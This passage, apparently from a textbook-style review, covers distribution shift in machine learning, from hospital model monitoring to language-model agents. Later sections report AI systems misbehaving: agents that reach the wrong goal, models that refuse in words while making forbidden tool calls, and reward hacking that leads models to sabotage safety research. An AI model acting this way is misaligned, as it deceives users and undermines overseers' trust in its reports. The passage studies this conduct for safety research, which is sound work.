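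Almansour and Tonguz tested eight versions of the statistical tests on groups of 16, 32 and 64 aerial photographs, because drones may need a warning after only a few images. They ran the tests on the image model's values just before its final layer. Larger groups generally made shift easier to detect, as in *Failing Loudly*. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the two curves instead of taking only the largest gap, did well even with 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance often missed the shift in small groups. However, these scores count only groups that had shifted, so a detector that always raised an alarm would get a perfect score.

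Methods that judge each photograph separately gave an answer within a few milliseconds but were much less reliable. If set to catch 95% of the photographs from the new collection, they would also have flagged 83% to 88% of those from the familiar one.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues left text for future work. Researchers have since proposed tests for text, including one in *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026). This test mixes the old and new samples and counts the old items whose nearest neighbour is also old. If each sample has 200 items and there is no shift, the count should be about 100. A higher count suggests a shift. *ASK-NN* reports that the test is competitive with MMD-type tests at detecting machine-written text and false statements by language models. This is promising, but it does not show whether the ranking in *Failing Loudly* also holds for text.

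*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) still follows the advice to monitor a classifier's outputs, applying the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to its scores. It also applies MMD to the classifier's internal representations, to detect shifts that leave the scores unchanged. MMD could therefore help detect the boar that the model mistakes for deer, provided the model represents the two animals differently.

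### Describing the change in words

A distance of 2.5 does not tell a developer what to do next, whereas "the new images show more trees" does. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, built a system called VisDiff that produces such descriptions. It works in two stages:

1. It takes 20 random images from each set, and one model writes a caption for each. The language model GPT-4 reads the captions and proposes differences between the sets. VisDiff repeats this with several samples.
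2. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, compares each proposed difference with every image in both sets. VisDiff ranks the proposals by how well they separate the sets and discards those that could easily be due to chance.

Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. GPT-4 graded each answer as right (1), partly right (0.5) or wrong (0), and its grades agreed fairly well with human grades. On the hardest pairs, such as people doing yoga in the mountains and people meditating there, VisDiff's first answer scored 61% on average, and the best of its first five answers scored 80%. On the easiest pairs, these scores were 88% and 99%. Because partly right answers earn half a point, the share of fully right answers may be lower.

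Nearly every image in these sets showed the difference, but shifts in practice rarely affect so many images. If 5% of the new images contain surfboards, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none. Even if one appears, GPT-4 has to identify the shift from a single caption.

In *LatentDiff*, Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tested how well such systems find rare differences between two sets of images. Both sets might contain dogs, some with surfboards in one set and some with motorcycles in the other. Images with the extra object made up about 5% to 50% of a set. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that also found drains and printed text in chest X-rays. It calculates how strongly each feature responds to the images in each set, ranks the features by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets, and describes each feature with the closest words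 from a list of 20,000.

Flora and colleagues scored each answer by how close its meaning was to the right word, with 1 for a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.55 and took about one hour, while VisDiff averaged 0.30 and took 5.4 hours. On the hardest pairs from VisDiff's own test, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.55 and 0.52, so the new method's advantage seems to be mainly in finding rare differences. Flora and colleagues designed the test on which their method did so much better, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the result.

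A sparse autoencoder can only find differences that it has a feature for. To find others, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the two sets, took the ten images most typical of each, and had language models describe them. Combining the two methods raised the score to 0.68.

These scores overstate how often the answer is exactly right. In a separate comparison, the sparse autoencoder method gave the exact word as its first answer in 7.8% of cases and among its first five in 23.9%. But under this stricter measure, some useful answers count as wrong. When one set contained horses, the method answered "pasture", from which a developer would still have learned a lot about the images.

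Sparse autoencoders can also compare texts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, had a language model read each document and recorded which of about 61,500 features, each with a description, became active. They then subtracted each feature's frequency in one set of documents from its frequency in the other. The top five features scored 0.75 for identifying differences in film genre and 0.8 for differences in tone, on the same kind of scale that Dunlap and colleagues used. Directly asking language models to find the differences cost two to eight times as much.

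With so many features, some will differ by chance. If Jiang and colleagues had tested each of the 61,500 features at the 5% level without a correction, about 3,000 would have shown a significant difference even if nothing had changed. When they compared texts with unknown differences, they had another language model check every proposed difference against the documents. A developer can also look for differences in one half of the data and check them in the other.

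With a correct description, the developer knows which images to label. If the new images show more trees, the developer can measure accuracy with and without trees and weight each result by that group's share of the new images, as for desert and forest. But the top-ranked description may not be the most useful, because these methods rank differences by how well they separate the datasets, regardless of how they affect the model. If every new image has a date printed in the corner and a tenth of them show snow, the date will probably rank first, even if only the snow causes errors.

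## Monitoring deployed hospital models for harmful shift

To decide whether to keep using a model, a hospital needs to know whether the model now makes more mistakes. A two-sample test can't show this. Counting mistakes requires outcome data, which may arrive late or never.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied the records of 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. It used 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, blood transfusions and imaging reports. The researchers simulated deployment by training the model on records up to 2018 and testing it on later ones, so no doctor acted on its predictions.

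The researchers looked for shifts without using outcomes. They used MMD, the similarity-based test from *Failing Loudly*, to compare the probabilities the model predicted for old and new patients. They then used outcomes to check whether each shift had made the model less accurate.

| Change | Shift detected? | Effect on AUC |
|---|---|---|
| From community hospitals to academic ones | Yes | Down 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over, up 0.07 for younger ones |
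| From academic hospitals to community ones | No | The model transferred well |
| Fewer BNP tests, used for heart failure | Yes | Down 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system |
| Fewer D-dimer tests, used for blood clots | Yes | Down 0.16 for digestive diseases |
| A more sensitive troponin test, used for heart damage | No | None reported |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Only in April 2020 | Varied over time |

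The detector found no shift after the troponin upgrade, although a change like that seems likely to affect a model. A change in how often staff ordered a test harmed performance more. One possible reason is that the researchers filled in missing results from the patient's other days, so fewer tests meant more estimated values. Changes in record-keeping can also reduce performance. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) cite an intensive-care dataset in which the AUC of models predicting death fell suddenly when the hospital changed its record system in 2008.

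Whether a shift is harmful can depend on the measure. When the model moved from community to academic hospitals, its AUC rose for younger patients, but a measure based on the share of alarms that are correct fell by 0.26. That measure tends to fall when deaths are rarer, even if the model ranks patients as well as before.

A change in the mix of patients can also make the original accuracy figure misleading, as moving the desert detector to the forest did. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives an example in which developers test an eye-screening tool on varied patients, but hospitals with poorer imaging equipment then use it.

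### When a change does no harm

Suppose a model diagnoses a disease from one blood marker. The marker has a standard deviation of 1 among both sick and healthy patients, and the developer sets the best cut-off for a population in which 25% are sick. Label shift occurs when the share of sick patients changes but the marker's distribution within each group stays the same. The table shows the model's error rate under this shift, in a simplified version of a simulation from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021).

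| Gap between the averages of the two groups | 10% sick | 25% sick, as in training | 75% sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.7% | 12.7% | 26.0% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 3.5% |

A threefold rise in the disease's prevalence adds only 1.6 percentage points to the error rate if the groups are far apart, but raises the error rate from 12.7% to 26.0% if they are close together. In the second case, a fall in prevalence makes the model more accurate. With enough patients, a two-sample test on the marker would detect all of these changes, but with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, only the rise to 26.0% is harmful.

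People are not good at guessing which changes will harm a model's performance. When Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits, only moving the digit sideways consistently harmed performance, though to a person it looked like the mildest change. Blur and zigzag lines drawn across the digit did less harm.

### An alarm that counts errors

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore monitor the error rate itself. Their rule raises an alarm after t patients if:

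L(t) > U + tolerance

Here U is an upper confidence bound on the original error rate, and L(t) is a lower confidence bound on the error rate since deployment. Suppose a model was wrong on 7% of 1,000 earlier patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas needed a margin of about 2.5 percentage points for chance with that many cases, which would make U 9.5%. If the hospital tolerates an increase of 5 points, the alarm sounds when L(t) exceeds 14.5%.

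The observed error rate must usually be well above 14.5% before this happens. If the model is wrong on 4 of its first 20 patients, the observed rate is 20%, but that could easily be due to chance.

The rule can use other measures of error, as long as each patient gets a score within fixed limits and the hospital averages the scores. If few patients die, a model that always predicts survival has a low error rate. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, is therefore often more useful for models that predict death. The AUC does not fit the rule directly, because it compares pairs of patients.

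### Why repeated checks need special bounds

An ordinary 95% confidence bound is valid for one check, at a time chosen in advance. If a hospital recalculates it after every patient, each recalculation adds another chance of a false alarm. If the hospital continues indefinitely with a model whose true error rate is exactly at the limit, a false alarm is certain. The Toronto simulation ran for 550 days, so a daily test at the 1% level would signal a shift on five or six days on average even if nothing had changed.

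The hospital could make each check stricter. One scheme gives check number i a fraction 6 / (π²i²) of the total 5% false-alarm risk, and these fractions sum to 1 over infinitely many checks. But the hundredth check then has a false-alarm limit of only 0.0003%, so the test becomes slow to detect real harm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas get better results from bounds based on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the model's error rate is above 14.5%. After each patient, she multiplies her money by:

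1 + s × (e − 0.145)

Here e is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, and s is the size of her bet. With s = 1, each error multiplies her money by 1.855 and each correct prediction by 0.855. If the true error rate is 14.5%, she breaks even on average, because 0.145 × 1.855 + 0.855 × 0.855 = 1. If it is lower, she loses money on average.

If the game is fair or unfavourable to her, her chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. This result, called Ville's inequality, applies to the whole game, so the hospital can check after every patient and raise the alarm when she reaches $40. The remaining 2.5% of the 5% risk allows for the possibility that the original error rate was above its upper bound of 9.5%.

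The time to an alarm depends heavily on how bad the model has become. These figures assume the best bet for each error rate:

| True error rate | Patients before an alarm, on average | Time with 20 outcomes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | About 4,200 | 30 weeks |
| 20% | About 330 | 17 days |
| 30% | About 47 | 3 days |

A real hospital doesn't know the true error rate, so it has to adjust the bet as it goes and will usually wait somewhat longer to detect a shift. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that a related method also has a shorter expected delay when the error rises more.

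A long period of good performance can delay an alarm based on the average error rate across all patients since deployment. Suppose the model has an error rate of 7% on its first 10,000 patients and 25% after that. The overall error rate would not pass 14.5% until the hospital had seen over 7,000 more patients.

One solution, described by Podkopaev and Ramdas, is to start a new test with every patient and raise an alarm when any test does. This weakens the guarantee. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the method guarantees an average of only 20 patients before a false alarm. To guarantee an average of 10,000, each test must have a risk of 1 in 10,000, so the gambler has to reach $10,000 instead of $40. That takes about two and a half times as many patients, so the hospital must accept either slower detection or more false alarms.

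Other betting methods, conformal martingales, bet against the claim that the data still follow the old pattern. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that these reacted similarly to a slow harmless change and a slow harmful one. The evidence for a shift can also fade once the new pattern has lasted long enough to look normal. *WATCH* (2025) develops a weighted version for monitoring deployed models. The weights can account for a change in the mix of inputs, as with the desert and forest images, so that an expected change does not count as evidence of a problem.

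### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

The error-based alarm needs outcomes, though they can arrive late. In the Toronto case, a hospital would know within two weeks whether each prediction was right, so the alarm would come about two weeks later than with immediate outcomes, plus any reporting delay. For other models, the hospital may never learn whether a prediction was right unless it pays a doctor to review each case.

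*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates a model's accuracy from its confidence. Suppose a model was wrong on 10% of old patients. The developer finds the confidence level that the least confident 10% of its predictions for those patients fall below, say 70%. If the model's confidence is below 70% for 18% of new patients, the method estimates an error rate of 18%.

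This assumes that, among the new patients, the share below the confidence level still equals the share of errors. The assumption held well in some tests, such as those with natural changes to ImageNet, where the estimates differed from the true accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average. The estimates were much worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar subgroups, as would happen if a "dog" class included breeds missing from the training data. On four such datasets, the average difference ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. A hospital that starts admitting patients from nursing homes could face a similar problem.

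The method also fails if the model is confidently wrong. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19 and was trained before vaccines were available. It would dangerously overestimate the risk for vaccinated patients. If its inputs don't include vaccination status, those inputs and the model's confidence could look the same as before.

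### Testing whether models disagree

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) proposes a different test, called Detectron. It trains new models to agree with the deployed model on old patients but disagree with it on new ones. If the new models can easily do both, the old data provide little information about how to classify the new patients, so there is less reason to trust the deployed model on them.

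The test needs a comparison because a flexible model can learn to disagree about almost any small group. Detectron therefore also trains models to disagree about groups of earlier patients who were not in the training data. It repeats this 100 times and raises an alarm if disagreement is more common among the new patients than in 95% of these trials.

Agreement on the old data takes priority. With 20 new patients, each disagreement about one of them counts for 1/21 as much as an agreement about an old patient, so even 20 disagreements count for less than one agreement.

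The researchers tested Detectron on heart-disease records from different countries. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, its best version detected the shift in 45% of trials with 10 patients, 88% with 20 and 100% with 50. The best-performing test in *Failing Loudly*, which compares class probabilities, detected it in 13%, 22% and 46%. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) selected Detectron because it works best with fewer than 100 cases.

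Detectron assumes covariate shift, so it may not detect a change in the correct answers for the same inputs. It detects disagreement, which suggests harm but does not measure it. Ginsberg and colleagues tested it on shifts that reduced accuracy, and they used unshifted data to set its false-alarm rate. Their results therefore don't show how often it would raise an alarm for a harmless shift.

### Why no method works for every shift

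Garg and colleagues prove that no method can always estimate accuracy correctly without either outcomes or an assumption about the type of shift. To see why, suppose a model predicts a severe infection whenever a blood marker is high. The marker was high in 180 of 1,000 earlier patients and is high in 500 of 1,000 new ones.

| Patients | Infected, high marker | Infected, normal marker | Model's errors |
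|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90 of 180 | 10 of 820 | 100 (10%) |
| New, if this is covariate shift | 250 of 500 | 6 of 500 | 256 (26%) |
| New, if this is label shift | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 100 (10%) |

With covariate shift, half of the patients with a high marker are infected, as before. With label shift, an epidemic has made the infection more common, but 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others still have a high marker. The hospital sees the same 500 high markers in both cases. Any method that uses only the markers gives the same estimate in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

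A few outcomes are often enough to tell covariate shift from label shift. If the hospital tested 20 new patients with high markers, it would expect about 10 to be infected under covariate shift and 18 under label shift. If it concluded that the shift was label shift whenever at least 15 were infected, and covariate shift otherwise, it would be right about 98% of the time in either case. Twenty outcomes are enough here because there are only two possibilities. If the relation between the marker and the infection could change in any way, the hospital would need more outcomes, including some from patients with normal markers.

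A hospital can also combine a few outcomes with many estimates. Suppose a second model estimates an error rate of 8% across 10,000 patients. The hospital checks 200 of them at random and finds an error rate of 12%, but the second model had estimated 9% for those 200. The hospital adds the 3-point difference to the overall estimate and gets 11%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this kind of correction to monitoring. The correction is reliable only if the hospital chooses the patients at random. Using only patients whose doctors had ordered a follow-up test could introduce a new selection bias.

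### Finding the cause of a drop

Once a hospital knows that its model has become less accurate, it has to decide what to change. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides the increase in error into parts caused by changed inputs and a part caused by a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. The method requires some outcomes from the new setting, but fewer than the hospital would need to train a new model.

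The relation can be compared only for kinds of patients who appear in both the old and the new data. The method therefore defines a shared mix, which gives each kind of patient a weight in proportion to:

p × q / (p + q)

Here p is the patient group's share of the old data and q is its share of the new data. A group missing from either dataset gets a weight of zero. In practice, patients have too many characteristics to sort into a few groups, so the researchers train a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones and calculate the weights from its output.

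Suppose a model meets three groups of patients:

| Group | Share, old | Share, new | Share, shared mix | Error, old | Error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 60% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 65 or over, living at home | 40% | 40% | 50% | 15% | 25% |
| From nursing homes | 0% | 30% | 0% | – | 30% |

The overall error rises from 9% to 20.5%, an increase of 11.5 points. The calculation moves from the old data to the new data in three steps:

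1. Changing from the old mix of patients to the shared mix, with the old error rates, raises the error from 9% to 10%. This adds 1 point, because the shared mix has more of the older patients that the model already found difficult.
2. Changing to the new error rates, with the shared mix, raises it from 10% to 15%. These 5 points come from the changed relation.
3. Changing from the shared mix to the new mix raises it from 15% to 20.5%. These 5.5 points come mainly from nursing-home patients, whom the model had never met.

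Each part suggests a different remedy. For the 1 point, the developer could retrain on the old records, giving older patients more weight. For the 5 points, the old records may be misleading, so the hospital could collect new outcomes or add an input that explains the change, such as vaccination status. For the 5.5 points, the hospital should collect records from nursing-home patients.

Cai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether people have a job. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, but only 61% in Maryland. If accuracy fell mainly because Maryland has demographic groups that are rare in West Virginia, surveying those groups could help. If similar people were more or less likely to have a job in Maryland than in West Virginia, the developer would need broader data from Maryland.

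The division between the two input parts is somewhat arbitrary, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, so a hospital should give little weight to a small difference between them. The result also depends on what the hospital records. If the older patients living at home had become frailer but nobody recorded frailty, the method would wrongly indicate a changed relation instead of a changed mix of patients.

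### Retraining after an alarm

Subasri and colleagues compared a model they never retrained with models they retrained on a fixed schedule or when the detector found a shift. Retraining after a shift worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. The best results came from updating every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data, with a 1% threshold for detecting a shift.

They report that this raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with the unchanged model. That gain is hard to believe, because the model's AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 across the groups of diagnoses for which they give figures, and a model scoring 0.44 less would be worse than guessing. They also seem to have chosen the retraining settings using the same period in which they measured the gain, which would make it look larger. Their results support retraining after a shift, but do not reliably show how much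 it helps.

Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals, but more data did not always help. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on increasing amounts of community hospital data, it did worse at academic hospitals. Training for too long on recent data also made the model lose what it had learned from earlier patients.

Retraining can make a useful model dangerous. Suppose a model correctly warns that certain patients are likely to die, and doctors save them with early treatment. These warnings look like errors in the records, so an alarm based on error rates may go off because the model is working. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, it may learn that such patients are at low risk and stop warning about them. The hospital should therefore record which treatments followed a warning and, before retraining, check whether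 they explain the apparent errors.

The hospital also has to test the new model on patients it was not trained on, because the original error bound applied only to the old model. Resetting the bound after each update can hide a gradual decline. If three updates each raise the error rate by 4 points, no single increase exceeds a 5-point tolerance, but the total increase is 12 points. Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule also works with a fixed limit, such as an accuracy of 80%, which the hospital can keep through every update.

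## Language models trained on chat and used as agents

The hospital models produce a probability, and a doctor decides how to act on it. An agent is a model that takes actions itself, such as moving through a game or changing records in a database. If its training data left out conditions it encounters in deployment, an agent can remain competent and still do the wrong thing.

### A coin at the end of every level

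Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which lay at the far right of every training level, next to a wall.

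When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but behaves as though the reward were for something else. If the agent had kept running into enemies, the problem would instead have been a loss of capability.

Going right is a shortcut, like the hospital markers on the chest X-rays. In the training levels, an agent that heads for the coin and one that heads right earn the same reward, so training on more levels of the same kind can't teach the agent to pursue the coin instead. The game already built a new layout for each level, but the position of the coin didn't vary. Goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when the researchers placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, and fell further when they did so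 in more levels.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent could then handle coins placed anywhere. But a little variety was not enough in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner. When they spread the cheese over an area around the corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the area was quite large.

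In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of the trials they counted. The reward was correct throughout training, but training gave no evidence of whether the colour or the shape mattered.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests in its written replies. To use the model as an agent, a company connects it to tools. The model can then write a tool call, an instruction that other software carries out, such as a database query. The user's request may be the same as in a chat, but the input also contains a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools and technical details of each tool. This is mainly covariate shift, because the right response usually stays the same. For example, the model should refuse a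 request for patients' private records in both settings.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether models that refuse in words also refrain from acting. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were given simulated tools in six fields such as medicine, finance and law. In 13,533 runs, the user asked for something forbidden, usually with a trick meant to get past the model's safety training. The researchers counted a gap when the model's final reply contained a refusal and no private data, but it had attempted at least one forbidden tool call. In one example, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried clinical data and exported a document.

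All six models produced such gaps. A third of the runs used a cautious system prompt, in which the developer's standing instructions required the model to check that each action was authorised and to leave sensitive data alone unless it had permission. The researchers still counted 219 gaps in these runs, a rate of about 5%.

The other runs used either a neutral prompt or one that encouraged the model to call tools. Across the three prompts, the share of runs without a forbidden call varied by 21 percentage points for the most consistent model and 57 for the least consistent. A company that tests a model with one prompt and deploys it with another may therefore learn little from the test.

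Some of the gaps are less contradictory than they seem, because the researchers looked for a refusal in the model's last message, after it had finished making calls. A model may have fetched the records, seen that they were private and then declined to pass them on. The query was still forbidden, but the user would have learned nothing private from the reply. A model can also have no gaps because it never refuses, so the researchers treat the rate of forbidden calls as the main measure of safety.

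In some runs, separate software checked each call and blocked the forbidden ones. All six models then leaked less private data, although they attempted forbidden calls just as often. The block works even when the model does not detect the danger.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares chat with tool use on 2,304 prompts. At worst, a model using tools failed to refuse 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. A model's refusal rate in chat was also a poor guide to how safely it used tools, so a buyer can't simply pick the model that refuses most reliably in chat.

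The researchers also measured the internal signal behind refusals in chat. In four of the five models, it was weaker while the model was choosing an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. But in four of the models, restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from making any call. The weaker signal therefore explains part of the problem, and something else about the tool setting must explain the rest.

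### Whether safety training in chat carries over

These tests used existing models, whose developers may have included tool use in their safety training. A more direct test is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, with no tool calls in the training data, and then give it a tool. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that this training reduced the share of harmful requests for which a model used the tool. The share fell by 19.6 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 61.5 for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Safety training in text can therefore carry over to actions. However, the researchers trained each model only once, and the same training method gave inconclusive results on other models.

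Safety training can also remove a fault from ordinary conversation but not from other settings. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated situations. The researchers trained an affected GPT-4.1 model on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest replies. It then gave no misaligned answers in the standard test, but still showed substantial misalignment when given a system prompt about coding. The same happened with GPT-4o.

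Emergent misalignment can also start from reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to do this on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. More varied safety training was one remedy that worked, but the most reliable was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the flaw is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer seems to make it misbehave more generally.

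In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated both the problem and the remedy with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so the model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They then checked for misalignment in other settings, including one where the model worked as a trading assistant and could frame a colleague for a legal violation to gain influence. Inoculation prompts kept misalignment close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. An earlier replication by others found no measurable benefit from these prompts, so the remedy may depend on the model or the training.

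Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful for finding flaws. When questioned, the model approved of reward hacking and defended this view in debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five. If the documents had no effect, the chance of these four runs getting the four highest scores would be one in 126. The model's answers were therefore a poor predictor of how later training would change its behaviour.

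OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) measures how such an effect fades as tests become less like the training data. The researchers took a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and another on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave badly. A third copy received neither set. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

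| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions close to the documents | Good examples best, no documents second, bad examples worst |
| Varied chat tests | No consistent difference between good and bad examples; both equal to or better than no documents |
| Agent tasks, such as coding problems that can only be passed by cheating | No significant difference on average |

On the multiple-choice questions alone, the documents would have looked like an effective safety measure. In the chat results, oddly, even stories about badly behaved AI seemed to help. OpenAI suggests that any documents on the subject may make alignment more prominent to the model. The experiment covers one kind of document and one model size, and OpenAI notes that it may have used too little text.

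### Choosing documents for a target

A developer who knows the intended use can choose training documents that resemble it. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, proposed a cheap way to do this, called DSIR. It needs a large pool of raw text and a small sample of the target, such as biomedical papers. It has three steps:

1. It reduces each document to simple features. It lists every word and every pair of neighbouring words, assigns each one to one of 10,000 buckets and counts how many land in each bucket.
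2. It estimates how common each bucket is in the target and in the pool. Multiplying these frequencies over a whole document gives the document's probability under each. Its weight is w = p(features) / q(features), where p is the target and q is the pool.
3. It draws documents at random, without repeats, with chances in proportion to their weights.

Suppose "enzyme" is ten times as common in the target as in the pool, "football" is a fifth as common, and all other words are equally common in both. A document that mentions enzymes three times and football once gets a weight of 10³ × 0.2, or 200. One that mentions football three times and doesn't mention enzymes gets 0.2³, or 0.008. The first document is 25,000 times as likely to be drawn.

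Importance weighting used the same ratio for the desert and forest images, but DSIR uses it to choose training documents. Drawing documents at random keeps some variety, whereas taking only those that look most typical of the target could leave out the target's less common kinds of document.

Xie and colleagues used DSIR to continue the training of RoBERTa, an existing language model, for eight tasks in computer science, biomedicine, news and reviews. All the methods for continued training used the same amount of computation. The scores are F1 scores, averaged over the eight tasks:

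| Documents for continued training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 82.2 |
| Random selection | 82.6 |
| Classifier with a noisy cut-off, as used for GPT-3 | 82.9 |
| Chosen by experts | 83.5 |
| Highest-scoring documents from the classifier | 83.7 |
| DSIR | 83.8 |

DSIR did as well as expert selection with much less labour. Its 0.1-point lead over selecting the classifier's highest-scoring documents is too small to matter, because results on some tasks varied by several points between runs. In a separate speed test, DSIR selected 100 million documents in 4.5 hours on one machine.

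Selecting training data for the wrong target lowered performance more than selecting for the right one improved it. Xie and colleagues tested models on tasks for which they had not selected the data. The worst choice of target for each task lowered F1 by 6% on average, and by as much as 30%, on a task about political bias in news. Their selection method, DSIR, gained only 1.2 points over random selection. Selecting data for a particular use is therefore sound when the developer is confident about that use, but a general mixture may be safer for a model whose use could change.

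DSIR is itself biased towards short documents because, as *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out, most pool documents lose a little weight with each additional word. If each word or pair multiplies the weight by 0.99 on average, a document with 100 of them gets a weight of about 0.37 and one with 1,000 gets about 0.00004. The paper reduces the bias by averaging the log weights over the document instead of adding them up. The bias would have mattered little in the RoBERTa experiment, where all the selected examples had the same length.

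*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested data selection on a much larger scale, with over 500 trained models. Its method scores documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, using numerical representations of meaning instead of word counts. The method matched the performance of a strong general filter with less than half the computation and improved results on nine of ten tasks. The researchers argue that every selection method has a target, even if nobody has stated it. Their target was a set of benchmarks, so the gain is useful to customers only to the extent that the benchmarks resemble what customers do.

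### Leaving a subject out on purpose

Developers can also select training data to keep a model from learning something. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes removing text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The work focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. An attacker can usually undo later safety training on such a model with a few hundred steps of further training.

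The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. In a smaller dataset used at the end of training, the list flagged 9.4% of documents, but a classifier that considered the whole text would have removed only 5.0%. Almost half of the flagged documents were therefore harmless by the classifier's standard.

To measure what the filtered models no longer knew, the researchers used a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to such weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, close to the unfiltered model's score of about 50%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately. On that second version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their scores on other subjects, common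 sense and reading showed no clear loss.

The filtered models also resisted learning the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. Models protected by later safety training withstood less than a tenth as much. Adding false information to the training data worked less well than leaving the subject out. It gave no clear additional protection and often raised the models' scores.

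But the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. These models had kept their general ability to read, and the abstract contained the answer, whereas the English-only spam filter could not have learned Finnish from one message.

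The exclusion therefore gives much better protection when a model answers from memory than when an agent can search the web. Adding a search tool doesn't change the model's training data, but it takes the model outside the conditions in which the exclusion works. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the material themselves, so the model would add little. This is convincing when the material is a single abstract, but less so when an agent can find and combine many papers.

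Another safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. Combined with filtering, it stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text. The ability to use supplied text can be an advantage for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because the company could give trusted researchers access to a database of the missing material and withhold it from everyone else.

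### Probes that worked only in English

Developers who can't rely on a model's words sometimes monitor its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers to detect something, such as a harmful request. Like the model, a probe can fail under distribution shift, because the text it monitors may differ from its training examples.

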